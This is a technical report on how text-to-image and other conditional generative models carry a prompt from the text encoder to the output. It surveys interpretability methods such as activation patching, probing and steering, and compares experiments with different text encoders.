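# Where Instruction Following Is Decided Inside Conditional Generative Models

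## How a prompt reaches the output, and how researchers trace it

A conditional generative model produces an image, a recording or a text to fit a user's input, usually a written prompt. The conditioning signal is the information that the model extracts from the prompt and that the output is supposed to match. These models often follow a prompt only in part. For example, a picture may contain the right objects in the wrong colours, or a song may lack an instrument that the user named. The output doesn't reveal the cause of the failure. The model may have lost the detail while turning the words into numbers, failed to deliver it to the part that generates the output, or delivered it to no effect, and each cause needs a different fix. A language model may also have the ability to comply but not use it, which is often hard to tell from the output alone.

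Image generators are the easiest place to start, because many of them handle the prompt and the picture in separate networks.

### From three words to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model, the design on which the Stable Diffusion family of open image models builds. When such a model receives the prompt "a blue pizza", a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, one vector for each. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes, the original Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. Rombach's team had trained the encoder and generator together in their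 own experiments, but freezing a pretrained encoder became common practice, which means the encoder does not change in response to the generator's mistakes.

The generator starts from random noise. It works on a latent, a small grid of numbers into which a separately trained network can compress an image and from which it can recover one. At each step the denoiser (in this design a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again) predicts the noise in the current latent. The sampling procedure removes some of that noise and hands the cleaner latent to the next step. After the last step a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. So the encoder processes "a blue pizza" once, while the denoiser consults the result at every step, in its cross-attention layers. Each of these computes

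$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=\varphi(z_t)\,W_Q,\qquad K=\tau(y)\,W_K,\qquad V=\tau(y)\,W_V.$$

Here $y$ is the prompt and $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, a table with one row per token. The latent at step $t$ is $z_t$, and $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal representation of it at this layer, with one row per image position. The layer uses the learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to compute a query for each image position ($Q$) and a key and a value for each token ($K$ and $V$). Multiplying $Q$ by $K^{\top}$ scores every image position against every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer's output at each position is the average of the token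 values, weighted by that position's softmax weights.

Suppose a position in the middle of the crust gives attention weights of 0.1 to "a", 0.3 to "blue" and 0.6 to "pizza". The colour can fail to reach that position because the weight on "blue" is too small, or because the value vector for "blue" carries little information about colour, whatever its weight.

The denoiser receives a captioned image with known noise added and predicts that noise. Training penalises the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, so it rewards following the caption only as far as this improves the prediction. Blue pizzas rarely appear in photographs, so training does little to teach the model to follow a prompt for one.

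Most such systems therefore run with an extra device that strengthens the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed it as a way to trade the variety of samples for the quality of each one. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

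Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise prediction of a network with weights $\theta$, $c$ is the conditioning signal (a class label in the original experiments, the encoded prompt here), and $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the combined prediction that the sampler uses. In $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, a null token replaces the prompt. One network can make both predictions because training randomly replaces the condition with the null token, with a fixed probability. The guidance strength is $w$, and $w=0$ leaves the ordinary conditional prediction unchanged. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) follows another common convention, which starts from the prediction without the prompt and adds $w$ times the difference, so that $w=1$ means no extra guidance. Comparing guidance strengths across papers therefore requires knowing which formula each paper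 uses.

The guidance formula can be written as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$, so guidance can only multiply a difference that the prompt already makes. If an encoder gave "a blue pizza" and "a pizza" the same embeddings, the two prompts would yield the same picture from the same noise at every value of $w$.

### Joint attention, and language models

Newer denoisers are mostly diffusion transformers (DiTs), built from transformer layers. Early ones kept cross-attention, but most of the leading models, according to *TIDE* (2026), now use joint attention, among them Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The attention formula stays the same. What changes is that text tokens and image tokens both supply queries, keys and values:

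$$Q=[Q_T;Q_I],\qquad K=[K_T;K_I],\qquad V=[V_T;V_I],$$

where $T$ marks text, $I$ marks image and the semicolon joins two lists of tokens into one. *EDiT* (2025) splits the result into four parts: image attending to image, image to prompt, prompt to image, and prompt to prompt. A cross-attention layer contains only the lookup from image to prompt. The new element is the traffic from the image back into the text.

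Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, built Stable Diffusion 3 this way because they judged a fixed text representation to be suboptimal. Their encoders remain frozen, and text and image have separate weights and interact only in the attention operation. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) explains that FLUX mixes such blocks with others in which text and image share projection weights. In both kinds of block, the text vectors change from one block to the next. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses that this differs from U-Net models.

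Joint attention makes a prompt harder to trace. In a cross-attention model, the encoder and generator are easy to separate because the encoder's output vector for "blue" is the same at every layer and every step. With joint attention, the vector for "blue" halfway through the network already depends on the half-finished picture, so an experimenter has to name the block and the step at which they read or swap it. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a single pooled vector, a coarse summary of the whole prompt, which enters the network along with the timestep and adjusts its layers. Swapping only the token vectors leaves that summary of the old prompt in place.

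A decoder-only language model, the standard design for chatbots, encodes the instruction, carries it forward and writes the answer in one stack of layers, and a single layer can contribute to all three. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Each token starts as a vector called an embedding. Every layer adds to that vector the output of its attention heads, which are lookups that run in parallel, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention reaches only backwards, so the words of an instruction can influence later positions but not the reverse. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it and repeats the process.

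### Presence, delivery and use

Whatever the design, a researcher can ask whether the information is present, whether the model delivers it, and whether the model uses it. For the blue pizza, the information is present if the encoded prompt varies systematically with the requested colour. It is delivered if that variation reaches the image positions where the pizza is forming, and it is used if the pizza comes out blue. A model can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. In a language model, these questions still distinguish functions, but those functions don't correspond to separate parts.

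In this report, an instruction is decided at a place in the model if replacing the internal state there with the state from a run on another instruction makes the output follow that other instruction. For example, one can generate "a blue pizza" while copying in the state from the same place during a run on "a green pizza". If the pizza turns green, the model decides the colour at that place, for that pair of prompts. It is not enough for the pizza to stop being blue, because almost any kind of damage could cause that.

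In a cross-attention model, replacing the entire output of the text encoder succeeds trivially because it is equivalent to typing the other prompt. The test becomes informative when the swap covers less, such as one token, one layer, one head, or only the later denoising steps. Swaps can also succeed at more than one place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state copied from late in a network already contains the results of earlier layers, so swapping it can succeed even if the layer it came from did not compute those results. Researchers therefore try the swap at many places and look for where it begins to succeed and where it stops.

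### The tracing methods

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label such as "blue" or "green" from a model's internal vectors, to test whether they contain that information. High accuracy shows that a classifier of that kind can extract the information at that place in the model, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues add that a probe may learn the task on its own instead of finding something the model had represented. A place where a probe is accurate may also be a poor place to make a repair.

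Attention maps take even less computation. Plotting the cross-attention weights for "blue" over the image positions shows where that word has weight. The map reflects the queries and keys, which determine where a head's information comes from, but omits the values and output weights, which determine what information moves. A later layer may also cancel a strong contribution.

Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activity to zero, and records what the output loses. A large loss shows that the component was necessary for something, but identifying what is harder. The activity behind a sentence about the Colosseum encodes the sentence's language, the landmark and the fact that it concerns a location, and Heimersheim and Nanda observe that deleting a component hurts if it served any of these. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software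 library for such experiments, warns that zeroing pushes activity outside the range the model met in training. Replacing activity with its average is somewhat milder. Diffusion models with classifier-free guidance allow an unusually clean ablation of the whole prompt, because they have been trained on the null token that replaces it.

Activation patching carries out the swap described in the working definition. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the destination prompt while replacing selected activations with the saved ones. Researchers patch image and music generators in the same way as language models. For a diffusion model, both runs should start from the same noise, because otherwise differences between the outputs could come from the noise as well as the prompt.

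The choice of prompt pair determines what a patching experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while patching between one of these prompts and its Italian translation traces the language. Similarly, patching between "a blue pizza" and "a green pizza" traces which colour the prompt requests, and patching between "a blue pizza" and "a pizza" traces whether the prompt requests a colour at all.

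Copying activity from the clean run, where the behaviour of interest occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not, tests which activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests which activity is necessary for it. Suppose the colour needs two heads together, one that carries "blue" and one that marks where the pizza is. Restoring only one head does not bring the colour back, but breaking either one ruins the result. If two heads carry "blue" redundantly, restoring either is enough, and breaking only one does no harm. Real language models do have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on backup heads, which take over when another head fails and made up about 70% of the lost effect in one study.

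Researchers usually report the outcome as a normalised score:

$$\text{patching score}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}.$$

Each term is the same measurement on a different run, for instance an image classifier's probability that the picture shows a blue pizza. In an invented example, the run on "a green pizza" scores 0.20 (corrupted), the run on "a blue pizza" scores 0.60 (clean), and the green run with activity copied in from the blue one scores 0.48 (patched). The result is $(0.48-0.20)/(0.60-0.20)=0.28/0.40=0.70$, so the patch has restored 70 per cent of the gap. This does not mean that 70 per cent of the instruction is located there. Scores for different places need not add up to 1, and a single score can exceed 1 or fall below 0. When the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is tiny and the score means little. Some tools also normalise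 the opposite experiment, so in *reward-lens* a score of 1.0 means by default that the patch has eliminated the behaviour.

The way a patch's effect is measured can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a token's logit in a language model may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. They prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, though a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can increase that difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit. A yes-or-no check, such as whether the pizza counts as blue, misses any contribution too small to cross the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that the copied state may be incompatible with its new context, or that the behaviour may be spread over more activity than the patch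 covers. It recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on prompts held back from the search, and control patches that use unrelated states.

Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state, giving $\hat{z}=z+\alpha v$, where $z$ is the original state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The vector $v$ is often the average state on prompts that show some property minus the average on prompts that lack it. If the output changes as intended, adding $v$ is enough to cause the change. But the model may not use that direction when it follows an ordinary prompt, and $v$ may also encode properties other than the intended one.

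### A component can be readable and necessary without the role

Three weaker tests, even combined, may not show that a head holds the instruction: whether it carries readable information about the task, whether removing it damages performance, and whether putting its activity back repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined this in three instruction-tuned language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 items in each family. Quirke searched for heads whose removal hurt one family more than the others, then moved their activity from a prompt requesting one computation into a matched prompt requesting another.

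Clock times in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5, while no other family lost more than 0.486. For the most important of the five, restoring its activity at the prompt's positions repaired 0.82 of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 0.06. This repair fraction is another form of the patching score, and likewise the fractions need not sum to 1. For all five heads together, they were 0.722 for prompt positions and 0.478 for answer positions, which sum to 1.2.

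Then came the transfer. Moving the head's activity from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209. Without a control, this would pass for a head that carries the instruction "add". But activity from a prompt that requested the *same* computation as the target, in a different surface form, raised it by 1.338. The patch was moving the general context of the source prompt, not the operation. Elsewhere the transfer mostly did nothing, or pushed the wrong way:

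| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

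For one Llama head that the table leaves out, a probe could identify from the head's activity which digit property the prompt asked about, with an accuracy of 0.92. But restoring that activity at the prompt's positions repaired almost nothing, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired everything. The head supports the answer as the model produces it, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of where the model selected the task.

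Because the transfer method might be too blunt to change anything, Quirke tested it with a vector already known to carry a task. Adding the vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but adding it to a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite left the rate at 0.00. Supplying a missing instruction is evidently easier than overriding an existing one, and only an override meets the working definition of "decided". In a tiny purpose-built transformer, the method did override an explicit cue, raising the source task's success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. This happened in only one of three training runs; the other two never formed a compact state to transfer.

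The method can detect some portable instructions, but the negative result is limited because nobody has shown that the method would detect one held by an attention head in a full-sized model. The full set of transfer controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the head experiments lack complete confidence intervals. Feed-forward layers and larger groups of heads may still hold portable instructions that single heads do not. The evidence against the usual inference is stronger, because the Qwen head passed every weaker test and then failed against its own control. In the pizza example, the equivalent mistake would be to find a head from which "blue" can be read, remove it, see the colour fade, and conclude that the colour is decided there, without having used that head to turn the pizza green.

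## What the text encoder keeps, mixes and loses

Suppose a model receives the prompt "a red dog and a white cat" and paints the dog white. The text encoder may have lost the pairing by giving this prompt the same vectors as "a white dog and a red cat", or the vectors may differ in a way that the generator never learned to use. The first problem calls for a different encoder, or vectors from a different layer of the same one, while the second may need only a better connection between encoder and generator.

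### How three kinds of encoder treat a sentence

In a cross-attention model, word order can affect the image only if the encoder represents it in the token vectors. Each image position receives an average of token values that doesn't depend on their order, so shuffling the rows of the encoded prompt would leave the image unchanged. The encoder's attention layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "dog" includes some information from "red", and the same words in a different order produce different vectors. A relation such as "on" must also be represented in some token's vector, but not necessarily the preposition's. In some models, it is in the vectors of the object words.

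Image generators use three main families of text encoder. CLIP was trained to match images with captions by comparing one vector for each image with one for each caption, taken at the end-of-text token. The mismatched captions seldom include the correct caption with two colours swapped, so this training does little to make the encoder record which colour belongs to which object. T5 was trained on text alone, by filling in missing stretches of a passage, and every token in its encoder can attend to every other. Decoder-only language models such as Mistral and Llama were trained to predict the next token. Their tokens can't attend to later ones, so in "a dog that is red" the vector for "dog" can't contain "red", and only later tokens can combine the two. CLIP's text encoder has the same restriction. The families also differ in size. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image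 Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a CLIP encoder of 354 million parameters with a T5 encoder of 4.7 billion and language models of up to 9 billion.

### Pictures from inside the encoder

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examines how the encoder mixes information by generating images from its intermediate layers. The researchers took the vectors of all tokens after a given layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and passed the result to the image generator in place of the finished encoding. The image then shows what the generator can produce from a partly processed prompt. They did this at every fourth layer in two open models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (which has a CLIP encoder) and DeepFloyd (which has a T5 encoder), with four noise seeds per prompt. Human annotators and the vision model GPT-4V answered about 66,500 questions about the images,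 such as whether a given object appeared in the right colour. The main results cover prompts that the full encoder handled correctly.

In DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16 of the 24, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Before that, the pictures often contained the right concepts but combined them wrongly, and Toker and colleagues call this early representation a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Rare animals appeared in later layers than common ones. With T5, the pictures changed from a generic animal to a mammal to the species, whereas with CLIP the first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal.

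The two encoders also differed in which noun appeared first. The researchers took captions with two nouns, one grammatically dependent on the other, and recorded which became visible at an earlier layer:

| Encoder | Position of the governing noun | First noun visible earlier | Second noun visible earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (DeepFloyd) | first | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 (DeepFloyd) | second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
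| CLIP (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | first | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

With T5 the advantage depends on the caption's grammar, while with CLIP it goes to whichever noun comes first. This pattern is consistent with T5 being trained on language and CLIP on matching captions to images, but each cell is based on only about 40 captions, and the two systems differ in many ways besides their training objective.

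The failures give the most direct evidence on whether encoders lose information. When a prompt with one coloured object or one relation failed, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture in about 80 per cent of cases. For prompts with two coloured objects, Toker and colleagues distinguished two patterns. With "a green cat and a blue rocket", each object appeared correctly at some intermediate layer, but the final image did not combine them. With "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Among prompts that failed consistently, at least one object did not take its correct colour at any earlier layer in 40 per cent of cases for DeepFloyd and 70 per cent for Stable Diffusion.

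The generator was trained only on finished encodings, so a wrong picture from layer 8 may mean that the layer holds the relation in a form the generator wasn't trained on. A correct picture is stronger evidence that the information is present, but each failed prompt gets another chance at every intermediate layer, so some of the 80 per cent may be luck. When an earlier layer succeeds and the final layer fails, the encoder may have lost the pairing or only made it harder for the generator to use.

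### Which tokens carry the content

The lens passes on all the token vectors together, so it can't show which of them matter. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports two experiments that test this by replacing some of the vectors. Image generators use meaningless padding tokens to extend every prompt to a fixed length, which is 77 tokens in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and 512 in FLUX, and their attention layers can use the padding like any other tokens. The researchers encoded each prompt normally, and also encoded a sequence containing only padding. In the first experiment, they replaced either the prompt's own tokens or its padding with vectors from the padding-only sequence, then generated an image. In the second, they made the same replacement inside the generator, before every attention block at every denoising step. They generated ten images for each of 500 prompts and measured how well each image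 matched its prompt using the CLIP score, which is the similarity a CLIP model assigns to the two.

In Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which have frozen encoders, the padding held almost no content when it left the encoder, and prompt tokens alone scored as well as the full encoding. The padding did carry content in two other systems, whose encoders had been trained for image generation. In one of them, LLaMA-UNet, images generated from the padding alone were closer to the normal images (0.48 on KID, a standard distance measure where lower is closer) than images generated from the prompt tokens alone (7.37). In Stable Diffusion 2, the KID was 31.09 for the padding alone and 0.02 for the prompt tokens alone. Most of the content in LLaMA-UNet's padding was just after the prompt. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

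Padding tokens that are empty at the encoder's output can acquire useful content a few blocks later through joint attention, in which text vectors change during denoising. In the second experiment, images that FLUX generated from padding alone scored 0.22 against the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for an empty one. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", padding alone produced a cozy picture that otherwise matched the prompt poorly.

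CLIP's training compared the vector of the end-of-text token with the image. When *Padding Tone* kept only this token and blanked the rest, the CLIP score fell only from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2. Swapping the vector for the word "blue" in such a model therefore leaves a second copy of the colour in the end-of-text token, so a failed swap may be weak evidence about where the model decides the colour. The scores don't show that the end-of-text token keeps colours attached to the right objects, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the CLIP score agrees poorly with human judgement on prompts that combine several objects and properties.

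### One decisive state in CLIP, many in the U-Net

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for single layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4 that could restore a concept after it had been corrupted. They added random noise to the embedding of the key word, such as "apple" in "a photo of an apple in a room", so that the image no longer followed the prompt. They then copied the activations of one layer at a time from a clean run into the corrupted one. The captions covered objects (168 captions), artistic styles (560), colours (560) and actions. The researchers evaluated the restored images by CLIP score and set the threshold for success from human ratings on ten prompts per attribute.

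The text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Across all these layers and token positions, only the state of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the key phrase restored the image. This held for all four attributes. The same layer and position restored the image in example images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

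In the U-Net, by contrast, many layers could bring the concept back. Basu and colleagues tested its 70 layers in the same way, restoring one layer at every denoising step. More of the effective layers were in the second half, where the network enlarges the image representation again. Which layers worked also depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, and many of the effective sites were self-attention layers or residual convolution blocks, which don't take the text encoding as input. Restoring one residual block still brought back the right object when the researchers replaced the whole text encoding with noise in every later cross-attention layer.

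That last result comes from a late patch, so it shows that the object can be present at that block but doesn't show where the object entered. The finding about cross-attention is therefore weaker than it looks, and a 2024 follow-up re-examined it by intervening directly on the cross-attention layers.

Within the encoder, Basu and colleagues went on to a stronger test, changing the weights so that one phrase would produce the state of another. They edited only the output matrix $W$ of the first self-attention layer, by solving

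$$\min_{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2.$$

Here $W'$ is the original matrix, $k_i$ is the input that the matrix receives at the last token of the phrase to be changed, and $v_i$ is the output that $W'$ gives for the replacement phrase. The first term makes the old phrase yield the new phrase's vector, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the matrix close to what it was. The problem has an exact solution,

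$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

which takes under a second to compute. For prompts about the president of the United States, the edit lowered the CLIP score for Donald Trump from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised it for Joe Biden from 0.22 to 0.29. Editing the later self-attention layers instead had no such effect.

This comes close to the working definition of "decided", since the image follows the replacement rather than merely losing the original. But the decision applies to the phrase, not the concept. After the researchers removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" could still produce it, and after they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in Parisian scenery. Other words can still prompt the U-Net to draw both.

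An early layer can be decisive even though Toker and colleagues needed many layers before a correct picture appeared, because the two experiments measure different things. Restoring the first layer lets all the later layers process a clean signal, while the lens cuts that processing off. A concept can enter in the first layer and become usable by the generator only near the last. The tracing captions also mostly described one subject with one property, and the researchers set aside counting and viewpoint because the unedited model often got them wrong. The single site therefore explains how CLIP registers "apple" or "Van Gogh", but doesn't show where CLIP determines which of two animals is red.

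### Changing only the encoder

If encoders lose relations, replacing the encoder should help most on prompts that depend on relations. Wang and colleagues tested this by training 27 image models with 12 encoders. Every model used the U-Net design and training recipe of Stable Diffusion 2 and was trained on the same 46 million captioned images. A small linear layer fitted each encoder's vectors to the U-Net. They tested the models on 1,600 prompts from GenAI-Bench, which labels each prompt with the skills it requires, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the images matched the prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and chance variation was at most 0.003.

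| Skill | CLIP, last layer | T5, last layer | Mistral, last layer | Mistral, all layers | bge-Gemma2, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.665 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Comparison | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.556 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
| Differentiation | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.744 |
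| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| Average, all prompts | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

A comparison prompt might ask for only the largest tomato to be red, while differentiation prompts involve similar things with different properties. "All layers" means the average of the normalised vectors from every layer of the encoder. Bge-Gemma2 is a language model fine-tuned to produce text embeddings.

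CLIP did worst among these encoders, especially on differentiation, although its small size and 77-token limit could also explain this. The ranking of T5 and Mistral depends on which layers the U-Net receives. With only the last layer, as was standard practice, Mistral scored well below T5. With all layers averaged, Mistral had the higher average score and tied with T5 on comparison. Averaging the layers barely helped T5 (0.741 to 0.747). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which specialises a language model's last layers in predicting the next word, something an image generator doesn't need.

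Among single layers of Mistral, layer 15 scored 0.725 and the last layer 0.675, while layer 0 scored only 0.375, and 0.200 on differentiation. Mistral adds position information inside its attention layers, so the vectors at layer 0 give the U-Net the words of the prompt without their order. The low score at layer 0 is expected if the mixing matters.

Increasing the Qwen2 encoder from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the average score from 0.655 to 0.683 but left the negation score unchanged at 0.55. The choice of encoder may matter less than the guidance strength, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 7.0 because changing it shifted scores so much.

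Later comparisons disagree about the best encoder. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested encoders for their open image model, *i1*, using a diffusion transformer with cross-attention. T5Gemma, a recent family with T5's encoder-decoder layout, beat the Qwen3 language models, their vision-language versions and a modern CLIP-style encoder. On DPG-Bench, which tests long, detailed prompts on a scale of 100, the 2-billion-parameter T5Gemma scored 84.66 and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 82.29. On a test of rendering long passages of text, they scored 0.211 and 0.076 respectively.

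*GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite ranking. In its image models, UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5, scored 54.67 on GenAI-Bench, while Qwen3-8B scored 72.42 with its last layer alone. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because UMT5 and T5Gemma are different models and a weak result for one is little evidence about the other. Zeng and colleagues also used only the last layer of each encoder, a setting in which Wang and colleagues had also found language models at a disadvantage. None of these studies compared T5Gemma with a layer-averaged language model in the same generator, so the best encoder remains an open question, and dividing the candidates into encoder-decoders and language models may be the wrong way to group them.

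### Combining the encoder's layers

Averaging gives every layer the same weight in every part of the generator. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Routing*, asked whether different parts of the generator need different layers. Their general formula for the text vectors that generator block $d$ receives is

$$H_d=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_d^{(l)}\,\mathrm{LN}\big(H^{(l)}\big),\qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_d^{(l)}=1,$$

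where $H^{(l)}$ is the output of encoder layer $l$, LN is normalisation and the weights $\alpha_d^{(l)}$ are positive. Setting every weight to $1/L$ gives the plain average. In the variant that worked best, each of the 24 blocks learned its own weights. All versions used Qwen3-VL-4B as the encoder and the same diffusion transformer with cross-attention. These GenAI-Bench scores come from a different judge model and run to 100, so they aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues:

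| Skill | Second-to-last layer | Plain average | Weights learned per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 79.04 | 81.10 | 81.67 |
| Spatial relations | 81.27 | 81.98 | 83.08 |
| Counting | 64.60 | 69.12 | 74.57 |
| Comparison | 66.70 | 68.19 | 72.29 |
| Differentiation | 65.39 | 70.49 | 74.31 |
| Negation | 71.21 | 71.51 | 74.05 |
| Average, all prompts | 74.96 | 76.82 | 79.07 |

The change improved counting by ten points and spatial relations by less than two. It added almost no parameters and about 8 per cent to the generation time. Learning one set of weights for the whole generator gave a score of 76.31, slightly worse than the plain average, so the benefit came from letting blocks use different weights.

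Weights that changed with the denoising step instead of the block scored 76.20 and made the pictures blurrier. The researchers attributed this to guidance, which makes the image clear up sooner than in training, so the weights for a given step suit a noisier image than the one present. Shifting the timestep to compensate improved scores by only about a quarter of a point on two benchmarks, which is weak support for that explanation.

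*GRAN-TED* offers another reason why a single learned mixture can underperform. The mixture's weights were still drifting after 200,000 training steps, so the generator had to learn from a changing text signal. With Qwen3-VL-8B, continuously trained weights scored 75.94 on GenAI-Bench, the plain average scored 76.17, and weights trained briefly and then frozen scored 77.01.

### Lost, or present in an unusable form

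Comparing layers can't show whether Mistral's last layer discarded information that layer 15 still held or only rearranged it. The last layer computes its vectors from those of earlier layers, so either is possible. A cleaner test keeps the encoder's output fixed and changes the component that receives it.

Zeng and colleagues kept T5Gemma as the encoder but changed the adapter, the small trainable network between encoder and generator. They replaced a simple adapter of 2.6 million parameters with a transformer block of 17.2 million. In the cross-attention model, the DPG-Bench score rose from 84.66 to 86.33 and the text-rendering score from 0.211 to 0.414. Extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same block on the image side of the network raised text rendering only to 0.250. An adapter receives only the encoder's output and can't restore anything the encoder has lost, so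 much of what the larger adapter made usable must already have been in the encoder's vectors.

The same adapter experiments cast doubt on a common reason for using several encoders, that each supplies something the others lack. Feeding the generator two identical copies of T5Gemma's output raised the text rendering score from 0.211 to 0.309 when each copy had its own simple adapter, but only to 0.225 when they shared one. Adding a second T5Gemma-type encoder instead gave 0.303.

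The length of training captions also affects how well a model uses the encoder's vectors. Zeng and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on long captions, short captions or a mixture, then tested them on the short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark of objects, colours, counts and positions. The model trained on short captions scored 0.47 and the one trained on long captions scored 0.17. Both used the same encoder and prompts, so the vectors contained enough information to score 0.47, but the long-caption model failed to use it. Repeating each prompt twelve times, which adds no information, raised that model's score to 0.49. Expanding the prompts with a language model raised it to 0.73, though expansion also adds detail.

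A text-only test in *GRAN-TED* supports the same conclusion. Each of its 6,641 items pairs a detailed caption with one true statement and several false ones that differ subtly, for instance in an action or a quantity. A small network trained on top of the frozen encoder condenses each text into one vector, and the encoder passes an item if the true statement's vector is closest to the caption's. Qwen3-VL-8B passed 55.4 per cent of items with its last layer and 56.8 per cent with all layers averaged, where guessing would give about 25. When given the same material as questions, the model answered 97.9 per cent correctly. The gap shows that a model can understand a caption and still be a mediocre encoder of it, but it overstates how much information in the vectors goes unused, because answering a question draws on every layer and on the model's ability to reason.

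The text-only score also predicted how well image models would do on GenAI-Bench. The correlation across eight encoder settings was 0.99, or 0.96 without the outlying UMT5. But how much information an encoder appears to contain depends partly on the method used to condense the text. Averaging the last-layer vectors over all tokens raised UMT5 to 50.6 per cent and lowered Qwen3-VL to 42.6, reversing their order.

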